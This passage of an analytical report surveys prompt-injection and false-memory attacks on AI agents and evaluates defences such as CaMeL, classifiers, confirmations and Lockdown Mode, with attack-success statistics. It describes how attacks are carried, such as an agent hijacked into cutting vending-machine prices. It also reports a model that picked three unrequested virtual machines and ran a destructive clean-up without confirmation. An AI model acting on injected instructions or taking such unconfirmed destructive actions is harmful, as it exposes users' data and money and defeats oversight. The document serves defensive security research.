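The headline rates are based on preselected cases. The researchers began with 200 cases, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 in which the memory then changed the agent's behaviour. They drew the 56 test cases from those 108. The 87.5% is therefore the success rate for false memories already known to work on that agent once stored. The tests also assumed that the e-mail had reached the inbox, so they don't measure how many such e-mails a spam filter would have stopped.

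Agents didn't always act on the false memories they stored. Across the six models tested, they stored nearly all the false memories about cybersecurity but were less likely to act on them later than on false memories about other subjects. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training.

They planned to report the attack to the developers of the affected agents and models before publication, and they don't describe any fixes from those developers.

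The other July study, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), tested a separate attack that planted a memory about 98% of the time. The planted memory took effect about 60% of the time on average. The study proposes a defence at both points, with a policy that restricts what the agent may save and a screen that checks memories before the agent uses them. It reports that this defence greatly reduced the attack's success and left the agents useful. Two checks make sense because a false memory that gets past the first still has to get past the second every time the system retrieves it.

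### Whether visible memory helps people notice

Many assistants let users read their saved memories, which should make tampering easier to notice. A false entry such as "this website is a trusted source" is in plain language, so a user who opens the list can understand and delete it. Users can't inspect a model's weights in the same way to see what fine-tuning has changed.

But people have to look at the entry and recognise it as false. Microsoft advises users to check their saved memories, but warns that people who suspect a problem may not know how to find or fix it. Zhang and colleagues assume that most users won't inspect their agent's files, particularly as weeks of notes pile up.

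They also tested a quicker kind of visibility. In one set of tests, the user asked the agent to check the inbox. In another, the user also asked it to report what it had checked and done. The table gives the share of attacks that met all three conditions.

| Agent and model | Scheduled check | User asks for a check | User also asks for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
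| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

On OpenClaw, one extra sentence from the user asking for a report reduced the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8%, or from 42 of 56 cases to one. Most of this reduction came from exposing the attack rather than preventing it. The agent still stored the false memory in 38 cases, compared with 53 when the user didn't ask for a report, and the memory still changed the agent's later behaviour in 27 cases, compared with 49.

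The report therefore helps mainly if the user reads it, notices the false memory and removes it. The experiment had no human users, and a language model judged whether each reply revealed the attack. A busy person might skim the report and miss an attack that the model would detect.

Asking for a report also suits an agent whose user is present. An agent that checks the inbox every hour may show a message only when it finds something urgent. For those agents, the developer could require approval before anything from an e-mail enters memory, or label each memory with its source. Zhang and colleagues recommend both, along with a log of changes. A label would help a user who finds "always use this bank account" in the list of memories see that it came from a stranger's e-mail.

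Untidy replies can help users notice an attack. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2% of the cases in which the user asked for an inbox check, but hid the attack in only 21.4%, because it tended to include its reasoning in the reply. GPT-5.4, which wrote shorter, cleaner replies, hid it in 82.1%. Making an agent more pleasant to use may therefore remove an accidental warning to users.

Stored history could help providers as well as users, for instance by helping them spot attacks like those of Davies and colleagues, in which each item looks harmless on its own. But a provider can keep that history in security logs that the model never reads, so an attacker can't use it to plant a false memory in the model's next session.

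## Features built to restrict the model

Features built to restrict the model or the text that reaches it should be the affordances most likely to lower expected harm. But they usually block some legitimate work too, and most have weaknesses of their own.

### Structured outputs

Before picking each token, the software enforces a structured output by giving zero probability to every token that would break the developer's format. This is like a very strong logit bias, except that the list of banned tokens changes as the reply grows.

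Suppose a shop's program uses a model to sort customers' e-mails into "refund", "delivery" and "other". Hidden instructions in an e-mail may still fool the model, but the worst it can do is choose the wrong label. A choice among three labels carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits. A free-text reply of 200 tokens, from a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry about 3,000 bits, which is enough to leak stolen data.

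*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) uses the same idea to protect agents that run on small open models. When the agent has to look up a value, such as the number of a calendar event, software extracts the candidates and the model can only pick one, answer "none" or ask the user. Ordinary code then blocks any action whose recipient, amount or destination doesn't appear in the user's request, unless the user confirms it. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. Much of this protection came from the code that checks each action, and only part from the restricted format. With the defence, the agents completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without it.

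A format restricts the shape of a reply but does not ensure that the reply is true. If a field must contain an e-mail address, an attacker's address meets the requirement as well as a colleague's. There is also little evidence on how well formats work alone. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) lists structured output validation among the defences that still need larger tests.

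Researchers have also studied format constraints as a weakness. The caller defines the format, and a format that leaves no room for a refusal may make it harder for the model to refuse, much as prefill could.

### Link checks

When an agent opens a link, it sends the website the full address, which may contain private data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker could trick a model into requesting such an address and then read the data in the website's logs. The user might not notice, because the agent may only be loading an image in the background.

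ChatGPT loads a web address automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded that exact address. The crawler has no access to anyone's conversations, so the addresses it records are much less likely to contain a user's secrets. With any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. ChatGPT uses this check rather than a list of trusted websites. Such a list would help, but some trusted sites forward visitors elsewhere, and a strict list would produce so many warnings that people might learn to click through them.

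The check doesn't make the page trustworthy, so the page can still mislead the agent. OpenAI expects this to happen sometimes. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, March 2026) described an e-mail attack that worked on ChatGPT in 50% of tests. It warned that classifiers screening incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie.

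OpenAI compares the agent to an employee who handles customer complaints. Some customers will lie to get a refund, so the company limits how much the employee can give away. An attack on an agent needs a "source", a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The link check guards one sink and, like the refund limit, still works when an attacker has deceived the model.

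### Confirmations

OpenAI also trains its models to ask the user before they take risky actions on a computer. The company sets a policy for high-risk actions, and developers who use the API can customise when the model asks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives these scores:

| Type of action | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| High-stakes communication | 1.00 | 0.99 |
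| General confirmation | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The card doesn't define the score, but it is presumably the share of test cases the model handled correctly. The newer model did no better than the older one, though there was little room for improvement.

These confirmations depend on the model requesting them. In one case inside OpenAI, a user told GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up on them. No attacker was involved, but confirmations wouldn't stop an attack either if the model failed to request them.

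Even when the model asks for confirmation, the user has to notice that something is wrong. If $c$ is the chance that the model asks about a malicious action and $v$ is the chance that the user then refuses, confirmation stops a share $c \times v$ of these actions. Suppose users refuse half of the malicious actions they are asked about. A model that asks 98% of the time then stops $0.98 \times 0.5 = 49\%$, and one that always asks stops 50%. Raising $v$ to 0.8 would help far more, stopping about 78% even if the model still asked only 98% of the time.

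$v$ may well be low. People who see many approval requests start to accept them by habit, and even experts get tired. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Approval dialogs can also mislead users, as Cursor's did when it left out the stolen login keys. Asking about everything would make the habit worse. OpenAI treats needless permission requests as a fault and also tests for them.

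### Sandboxes and Lockdown Mode

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. ChatGPT runs its apps in one, along with code from Canvas, its workspace for writing and programming. If the code tries to communicate unexpectedly, the sandbox can detect this and prompt the user for consent.

Lockdown Mode, a setting in ChatGPT, takes that choice away. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, it makes these changes:

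- ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests to outside sites.
- Deep research and agent mode, which let ChatGPT work on longer tasks, are off.
- ChatGPT can't download files or retrieve images from the web.
- Users can't approve network access for code from Canvas.

The section on tools described an agent with 12 leak paths. A mode like this would remove all of them if it closed both of the agent's outward channels. But the agent would still have its untrusted sources, and OpenAI warns that instructions hidden in a cached page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

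Lockdown Mode doesn't close every channel either. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In organisation-managed workspaces, apps can stay on unless an administrator disables them. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable untrusted apps, or actions whose effects an attacker might be able to see.

The setting seems to add very little that an attacker could use, apart from the switch that turns it off. Its main drawback is that it removes some of ChatGPT's most useful features, and OpenAI says most people don't need the setting. Willison (2026), who has spent years criticising weak defences against prompt injection, wrote that it "looks really good to me".

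### Moderation endpoints and classifiers

A moderation endpoint is a classifier that checks text for categories such as violence or self-harm. It doesn't block anything itself, so developers have to call it from their programs and decide what to do with the result. An attacker who can call the same endpoint can learn what it flags.

Providers run other classifiers themselves, whether or not the customer wants them. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI says Sol's safeguards against cyberattacks block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. They also block some harmless requests, so users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

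Classifiers that look for prompt injection can be much more disruptive. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which an agent has to follow some instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defence, 10% with the classifier PIGuard, and none with ProtectAI's classifier. These classifiers couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

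A third classifier, PromptGuard2, didn't hurt performance when there was no attack. Under attack, GPT-4o completed only 21% of the tasks with PromptGuard2, compared with 56% without a defence. When PromptGuard2 detects an injection, it discards the tool's whole result, including anything the agent needs. The filter may therefore help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent's work.

Some filters interfere less with an agent's work than others. In tests reported in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), two filters each left an attack success rate of 7.5%, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with one and 90% with the other.

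A classifier can also block a defensive action. In August 2026, Willison discussed a case involving Auto Mode, which uses a classifier to approve or block a Claude coding agent's commands. Auto Mode let a malware process start, and when Claude detected the problem, Auto Mode blocked the command that would have stopped the malware. Willison concluded that an agent at risk of attack should run in a sandbox with restricted network access.

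### CaMeL

Some researchers try to protect agents by redesigning the whole system instead of adding a filter. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) is an influential design of this kind.

Willison explains it with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last e-mail and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

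1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the e-mail, and writes a short program: fetch the e-mail, extract the address, send the reminder.
2. Separate software, called an interpreter, runs the program.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns an address. A structured output ensures that it returns an address and nothing else.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where the address came from. If the recipient isn't on the user's trusted list, it can ask the user before sending.

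Instructions hidden in the e-mail can't add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never sees them. They could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, which would fit the format, and the interpreter's check is meant to catch this.

In the original results, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). It completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system (*Prompt Injection 2.0*, 2025).

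Later tests confirmed the low attack rates but showed much greater drawbacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) put CaMeL on every agent in a team and tried five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs. The table also includes the CaMeL results from the CapLite and AgentDyn papers.

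| Test | Attack success, without → with CaMeL | Tasks completed, without → with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | down 21.6 points on average |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 open models | 16.7% → 0.1% | 59.4% → 24.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, AppWorld | 50.0% → 0% | 82.5% → 33.7% |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench | 44.4% → 0% | 82.2% → 0% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |

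(Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks and completed tasks on different benchmarks. Wang and colleagues caution that difficulties in delivering their attacks to CaMeL also affected its results.)

Zero successful attacks means little when the agent also completes zero tasks.

The kind of task explains much of the difference between these tests. CaMeL has to write its program before it reads anything. That works for a request like "pay this bill", where the agent reads a file and sends the money. Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, whereas all the tasks in their own test do.

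The strength of the model matters too. With some small models, CaMeL's programs often failed to run, in one case 68% of the time. For GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the average loss was only 13.4 points. But CaMeL could add little protection in this test, because attacks on these two models succeeded at most 1.5% of the time without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, have worked on every leading model. CaMeL also used 2.3 times as many tokens as an undefended agent on AppWorld and more than three times as many in the tests on open models.

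CaMeL can also fail when one agent puts untrusted text into a request to another, because the second agent treats that text as its user's instructions. Every attack that got past CaMeL in tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues worked this way. When they sent instructions and data between agents separately, no attacks succeeded, but the task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The privileged model plans in advance for many possible situations and includes checks, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to the plan, but a deceptive screen could cause a check to return a false answer and make the agent follow the wrong branch of the plan.

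*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simpler adaptation that checks shell commands and found no clear reduction in attacks, though this result may not apply to the full design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that CaMeL's security claim is based on an argument from its design, not a proof. Still, the tests of the full design are good evidence both that a restriction can block most injected instructions and that it can make an agent far less useful.

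### Controls and affordances

Someone who believes that every new affordance enlarges the attack surface could reply that link checks and Lockdown Mode are controls, not affordances, because they don't let the model do anything new. They could add that nobody who warns about new features has filters in mind.

This is a reasonable reply, but it needs a way to tell controls from affordances. If a control is any feature that reduces harm, by definition no affordance can reduce harm, and no evidence could count against the claim.

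Sorting features by purpose doesn't work either. One developer might turn on structured outputs so that a program can process the replies, and another might do it to limit what a hijacked model can write. Both get the same protection, so it would be odd to call the setting an affordance for one and a control for the other.

It is more useful to ask who holds the feature and whether an attacker can decline to use it. Let $p_{\text{off}}$ be the chance that an attack works without the feature and $p_{\text{on}}$ the chance that it works with it. An attacker who can choose will pick the better option, which gives a chance of

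$$\max(p_{\text{off}},\, p_{\text{on}}) \ge p_{\text{off}}.$$

An optional feature therefore never makes an attack harder for an attacker who can choose whether to use it. If someone else imposes the feature, the attacker's chance of success is $p_{\text{on}}$, which may be lower than $p_{\text{off}}$.

Structured outputs can limit an attack or give the attacker another option, depending on who controls the format. If a shop uses a model to answer e-mail, a stranger who writes in can't change the format of the reply, which limits the damage they can do. But an API customer who wants harmful text can leave the format out, or write one that makes it harder for the model to refuse.

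The same test works for the other features:

| Feature | Who imposes it | Who can get around it by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Link check | OpenAI | A user who approves the link |
| Confirmation | OpenAI or the developer | A user who approves the action |
| Lockdown Mode, personal account | The user | The user, for one chat or altogether |
| Lockdown Mode, managed workspace | An administrator | A workspace owner |
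| Moderation endpoint | The developer | The developer |
| Provider's own classifiers | The provider | Someone who runs an open model instead |

A moderation endpoint can protect a shop from its customers, but it can't protect the public from a malicious developer, because that developer will never call it. The provider's own classifiers cover both cases, as long as the attacker needs that provider's model.

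In several rows, the user whom the feature protects is the one who can get around it. An outside attacker can't switch off Lockdown Mode on someone's personal account, but might persuade that person to do it. Persuading an employee in a managed workspace is less likely to work, because only a workspace owner can remove the restriction.

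## Attack success rates across interfaces and model generations

System cards now report prompt injection results separately for coding agents, browsers and other interfaces, so readers can compare one model across several interfaces or several models on the same one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which introduces the company's automated attacker, says browsers and connected apps are necessary for real work but also "create more opportunities for malicious actors to influence model behavior". The measured attack success rates differ between interfaces, but they differ at least as much between attackers, models and safeguards.

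### What a rate "within k attempts" means

A prompt-injection test consists of scenarios, such as summarising an e-mail that contains hidden instructions. The cards report the share of all attempts that succeed, the share of scenarios in which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, or both.

These numbers can be far apart. Suppose there are $n$ scenarios, and a single attempt in scenario $i$ works with probability $p_i$. If the attempts are independent, the expected share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within $k$ attempts is

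$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Two hypothetical models each fail on 5% of single attempts. Model X has a 5% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the scenario. Model Y has a 50% chance per attempt in a tenth of the scenarios and never fails in the others. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker beats X in $1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 54\%$ of scenarios and Y in about 10%.

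Real models seem to have some of Y's unevenness. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. If Sol were equally weak in every scenario, the rate of at least one success in 15 attempts would be about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The unevenness is clearer in Opus 5. When it operated a computer, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

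The relevant $k$ depends on the attacker. An attacker who sends one e-mail to a stranger's assistant gets one try, while one who can set up a copy of the agent can practise hundreds of times first. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and risk detection with each attempt.

### The same model on different interfaces

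For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, the differences look dramatic. Anthropic got these results with thinking on and no extra safeguards:

| Interface | Single attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Browser | 0.29% | 2.06% within 10 |
| Computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |

In computer use, the model works directly with what is on the screen, much as a person would. With safeguards, a persistent attacker still succeeded in 57.1% of scenarios, down from 78.6% without them.

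The gap between coding and computer use in these results may come mostly from the use of different attackers, rather than from the agent's ability to operate a desktop. Anthropic had just switched to a stronger attacker for computer use because the old one no longer succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking on. Against the old attacker, Opus 4.6 with thinking had a 0% attack success rate in computer use too. With thinking off, the new attacker raised the success rate within 200 attempts from 7.14% to 85.7% on the same model and interface.

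Anthropic's July card covers more models. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, again with thinking on and no extra safeguards:

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Sonnet 5 does worst in computer use, not in the browser, so a more dangerous interface or a harder test can't alone explain the browser results. Attacks on Mythos 5 worked 66 times as often in the browser as in coding, compared with three times as often for Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. When it launched Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. A customer who relied on that result would not have expected attacks to succeed so often in the browser.

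An attacker who can reach several interfaces will probably pick the weakest. Suppose a company has a coding agent built on Mythos 5 and gives it a browser. If the rates carry over, the attacker's best chance on a single attempt rises from 0.45% to 29.7%. If the company starts with the browser and adds coding, the best chance stays at 29.7%. Both additions create new possible attacks, but only one makes the agent easier to beat. (This assumes that the two interfaces don't affect each other. Anthropic tested each one separately, so its results can't show whether the combination is worse.)

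OpenAI's figures are harder to compare across interfaces. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI scores Sol 1.000 against attacks through connectors and 0.910 against attacks through search and function calls, where 1 is perfect. But the attacks in the search and function-call test were stronger, so the lower score doesn't show that function calls are the weaker interface. OpenAI also acknowledged in its GPT-5.2 card that its connector and function-call tests came from the same data as its training. A high score on such a test shows that the model learned to resist those attacks, but it may not resist new ones.

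### Newer models and added safeguards

The same OpenAI tests do show progress between models. On connectors, the score rose from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.971 for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On search and function calls, it rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.697 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By September 2026, OpenAI had stopped using both tests because recent models did so well on them.

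Anthropic's browser test lets readers compare the effect of changing the model with the effect of adding safeguards. It has 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. The safeguards are those of auto mode, which screens both what the model reads and what it tries to do.

| Model, with thinking | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, auto mode | Scenarios, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
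| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 cut the attack success rate by 88%, while adding auto mode to Opus 4.8 cut it by more than 99%. A company worried about its browser agent would have gained more from adding the safeguards than from waiting for the next model, and could have kept the browser.

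Zero successes in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent might meet. Anthropic doesn't report how much legitimate work auto mode blocked in this test.

The Opus 4.6 card offers rare data on the trade-off between false alarms and successful attacks. Anthropic updated its browser safeguards and reported 15 times fewer false alarms in real use. In testing, the share of scenarios with a successful attack on Opus 4.6 rose from 0.26% to 0.77%, or from about one to three of 389 scenarios. Many customers would accept that exchange, and the increase could be due to chance because the counts are so small.

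The same kind of safeguard can also work better on one interface than another. Anthropic's probes check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. On Opus 4.8 with thinking, they cut the attack success rate by 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use. With the probes, the number of computer-use scenarios with a successful attack rose from seven to eight, which is probably noise.

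Comparing results from different cards is a less reliable way to measure progress. In computer use, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 11 of 14 scenarios for Opus 4.6, 7 for Opus 4.8 and 1 for Opus 5. Anthropic said in February that it would use the stronger attacker from then on, so these results may be roughly comparable. But in coding, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.6 in February to 7.03% for the newer Opus 4.8 in July. The rise seems more likely to reflect a better attacker than a worse model, but this can't be confirmed because the July results don't include Opus 4.6.

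The Gray Swan benchmark avoids some of this difficulty by testing many models with the same attacks. Gray Swan built it with British and American government testers and several AI companies. Contest participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking data or sending money, in 28 scenarios, and Gray Swan kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The rate of success within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The scenarios combine coding, computer use and other tools, so the benchmark is better for comparing models than for comparing interfaces.

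OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar improvement. On a larger Gray Swan set, the attack success rate within 15 attempts is 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI then used Astra to power "dots", agents that run all the time. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, uses connected tools, and can follow up by e-mail, text message and Slack, so dots add many interfaces. To test them, OpenAI sent dots 16,600 malicious e-mails mixed with ordinary ones, in 100 separate runs. It also let an automated attacker revise its e-mails after each failure, for a total of 2,638 attempts. None of the attacks in either test succeeded.

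Having no failures in 100 runs is impressive for an agent that attackers can reach in so many ways, but the true failure rate could still be almost 3% per run. Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules in response and says it is still working on known vulnerabilities. It didn't run the same e-mail attacks on Astra without the always-on features, so the tests don't show what effect those features had.

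There is less evidence for the newest models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's September card, reports that resistance to indirect prompt injection improved again. In late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra among its recent updates, but no card for GPT-6.2.

### GPT-Red

A low attack success rate can mean that the model is strong or that the attacker is weak. In a copy of a public contest, human attackers succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 13% of scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded in 84%.

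GPT-Red also worked outside the laboratory, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal and used it to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model as its user. One family of direct attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on Sol.

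Sol resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which arrive through outside content, and Astra resisted 99.79%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. Between the same two models, the Gray Swan rate fell by a factor of about three. The two tests use different units, but a model would plausibly improve most against the attacker it trained with.

OpenAI says it checked that GPT-5.6's gain in robustness didn't come from refusing legitimate work. If so, the newer models are safer with the same tools. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an interface is equally dangerous whichever model uses it, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that each tool adds possible attacks.

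### Why figures from different laboratories can't be ranked

GPT-5.6 Sol has at least six published figures for attacks through outside content:

| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Known attacks through connectors | 0% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| Stronger attacks through search and function calls | 9.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
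| Instructions on a message board for AI agents | 52% |

(For the connector and function-call tests, the table treats OpenAI's scores as the share of attacks that the model resisted.)

Sol's attack success rate can look as low as 0% or as high as 52%, depending on which test someone chooses to quote. The 52% comes from a message-board test that OpenAI revised repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so it is no more typical than the 0%. Some of the other differences come only from how the testers count. On the smaller Gray Swan set, Sol's single-attempt rate was 3.1%, close to GPT-Red's 3.77%.

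Sol's results allow a rough comparison between OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5. Astra's attack success rate on the larger Gray Swan set was 31% of Sol's. If the same ratio held on the smaller set, Astra would score about 6.3%, still worse than Opus 5's 2.0%. But the larger set's 680 extra attacks might affect the models differently. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested its own models without them. Ranking the models would require testing them all on the same attacks under the same conditions.

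Even a shared benchmark can favour some models. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable with the others, because participants in the contest that supplied the benchmark had developed attacks against that model.

Which of a company's models is more vulnerable can depend on the attacker. On Gray Swan's smaller set, the attack success rate was 43.9% for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna and 20.0% for Sol. But according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-Red's indirect attacks worked on Luna 2.94% of the time, less often than on Sol.

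### Whether extended thinking helps

Thinking gives a model a chance to notice that an instruction doesn't belong to its task, but also more opportunity to find reasons to follow it. Anthropic tested six models with thinking on and off. The table shows how much turning thinking on changed the share of attack attempts that succeeded, in percentage points and without extra safeguards. A plus sign means that attacks worked more often with thinking on.

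| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | −13.3 | +22.8 | +4.22 |
| Opus 4.5 | −0.4 | −7.4 | +1.34 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 | −2.2 | −0.20 |
| Opus 4.8 | −10.41 | +0.93 | +13.7 |
| Sonnet 5 | +0.02 | −3.79 | −0.08 |
| Opus 5 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.60 |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in nine cases, raised it in eight and made no difference in one. Many of the changes are too small to matter, but the large ones also include both increases and decreases. For Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.8, thinking made attacks much less successful in coding and more successful in the browser.

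Opus 4.6's results on an older Gray Swan benchmark were similarly surprising. Attackers succeeded within 100 attempts in 21.7% of cases with thinking and 14.8% without, although Anthropic had previously found that thinking made its models more robust. Anthropic was still investigating when it published the system card, but was limited in what it could learn without access to the scenarios or the model's replies. It didn't see the same pattern in its other tests of Opus 4.6.

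OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, offers little evidence on whether reasoning makes an agent safer. Sol gets a perfect score on the connectors test at its lowest reasoning setting. The July version also had a perfect score, so the test is too easy to reveal any effect of reasoning. To find out, a developer has to test the agent on the interface it will use.

### What vulnerability counts can show

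Another way to judge a feature is to count the vulnerabilities that people report after its launch. This has the advantage of covering real products. But the number of reports depends on how many flaws exist ($V$), what share of them researchers find ($f$) and what share of those they publish ($r$):

$$\text{reports} = V \times f \times r$$

In an invented example, a popular connector has 10 flaws, and researchers find 60% of them and publish 90% of what they find, which gives $10 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 5.4$ reports. An obscure connector has 20 flaws, and researchers find 20% of them and publish half of what they find, which gives $20 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 = 2$ reports. The popular connector has nearly three times as many reports even though it has half as many flaws.

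Bug bounties change $f$ and $r$ directly. Anthropic has run bounties in which participants attack its latest model, and in July it was still setting one up for Opus 5. When such a programme opens, reports should rise even if the product stays the same. A programme's rules also affect which flaws count. OpenAI's bounty, for example, excluded the weakness in ChatGPT apps. Automated attackers could lower the public count if they help companies find and fix flaws before launch without publishing them.

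Database entries also differ in what they describe. One entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, AVID (2026), records that an automated scanner tried a set of prompt-injection attacks on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model passed 253 of 256 checks. The entry names the model, its developer and the company hosting it, but it concerns a test of the model, not a feature of any product. Someone counting entries would still count it the same as a flaw that exposed a company's e-mail.

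To connect reports with features, a database would have to record which features each attack needed, when they became available and how many people used them. *MCP-in-SoS*, the study of tool servers, sorted weaknesses by the part of the interface they affected, but it did not record what happened before and after a launch.

Sorting reports by feature would still involve some arbitrary choices. A database's maintainers could file the Claude for Chrome flaw under the browser extension, the mode that let Claude act without asking, or both, and each choice would give a different count.

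A well-documented vulnerability report proves that a feature can fail in a particular way, but even many reports don't show how often it fails. An absence of reports may only mean that nobody has looked.

### A fair test of one feature

Anthropic removed prefilled replies at the same time as it released Opus 4.6, so a fall in misuse could have come from either the removal or the new model. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models". This makes a security motive more plausible, although Anthropic doesn't state that it was the reason for the removal. Anthropic adds that Opus 4.6 is still vulnerable, though less than other models, to callers who invent whole earlier replies.

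To separate them, Anthropic would have had to test Opus 4.6 with prefilling switched on and off. More generally, a fair comparison of one feature needs:

- the same model and surrounding software, with only the feature changed
- equally skilled attackers, with the same time and number of attempts, who can adapt to each version
- old attacks as well as new ones, since the feature may make the old ones easier or harder
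- ordinary tasks, to show whether the agent is still useful
- enough scenarios to detect a realistic difference.

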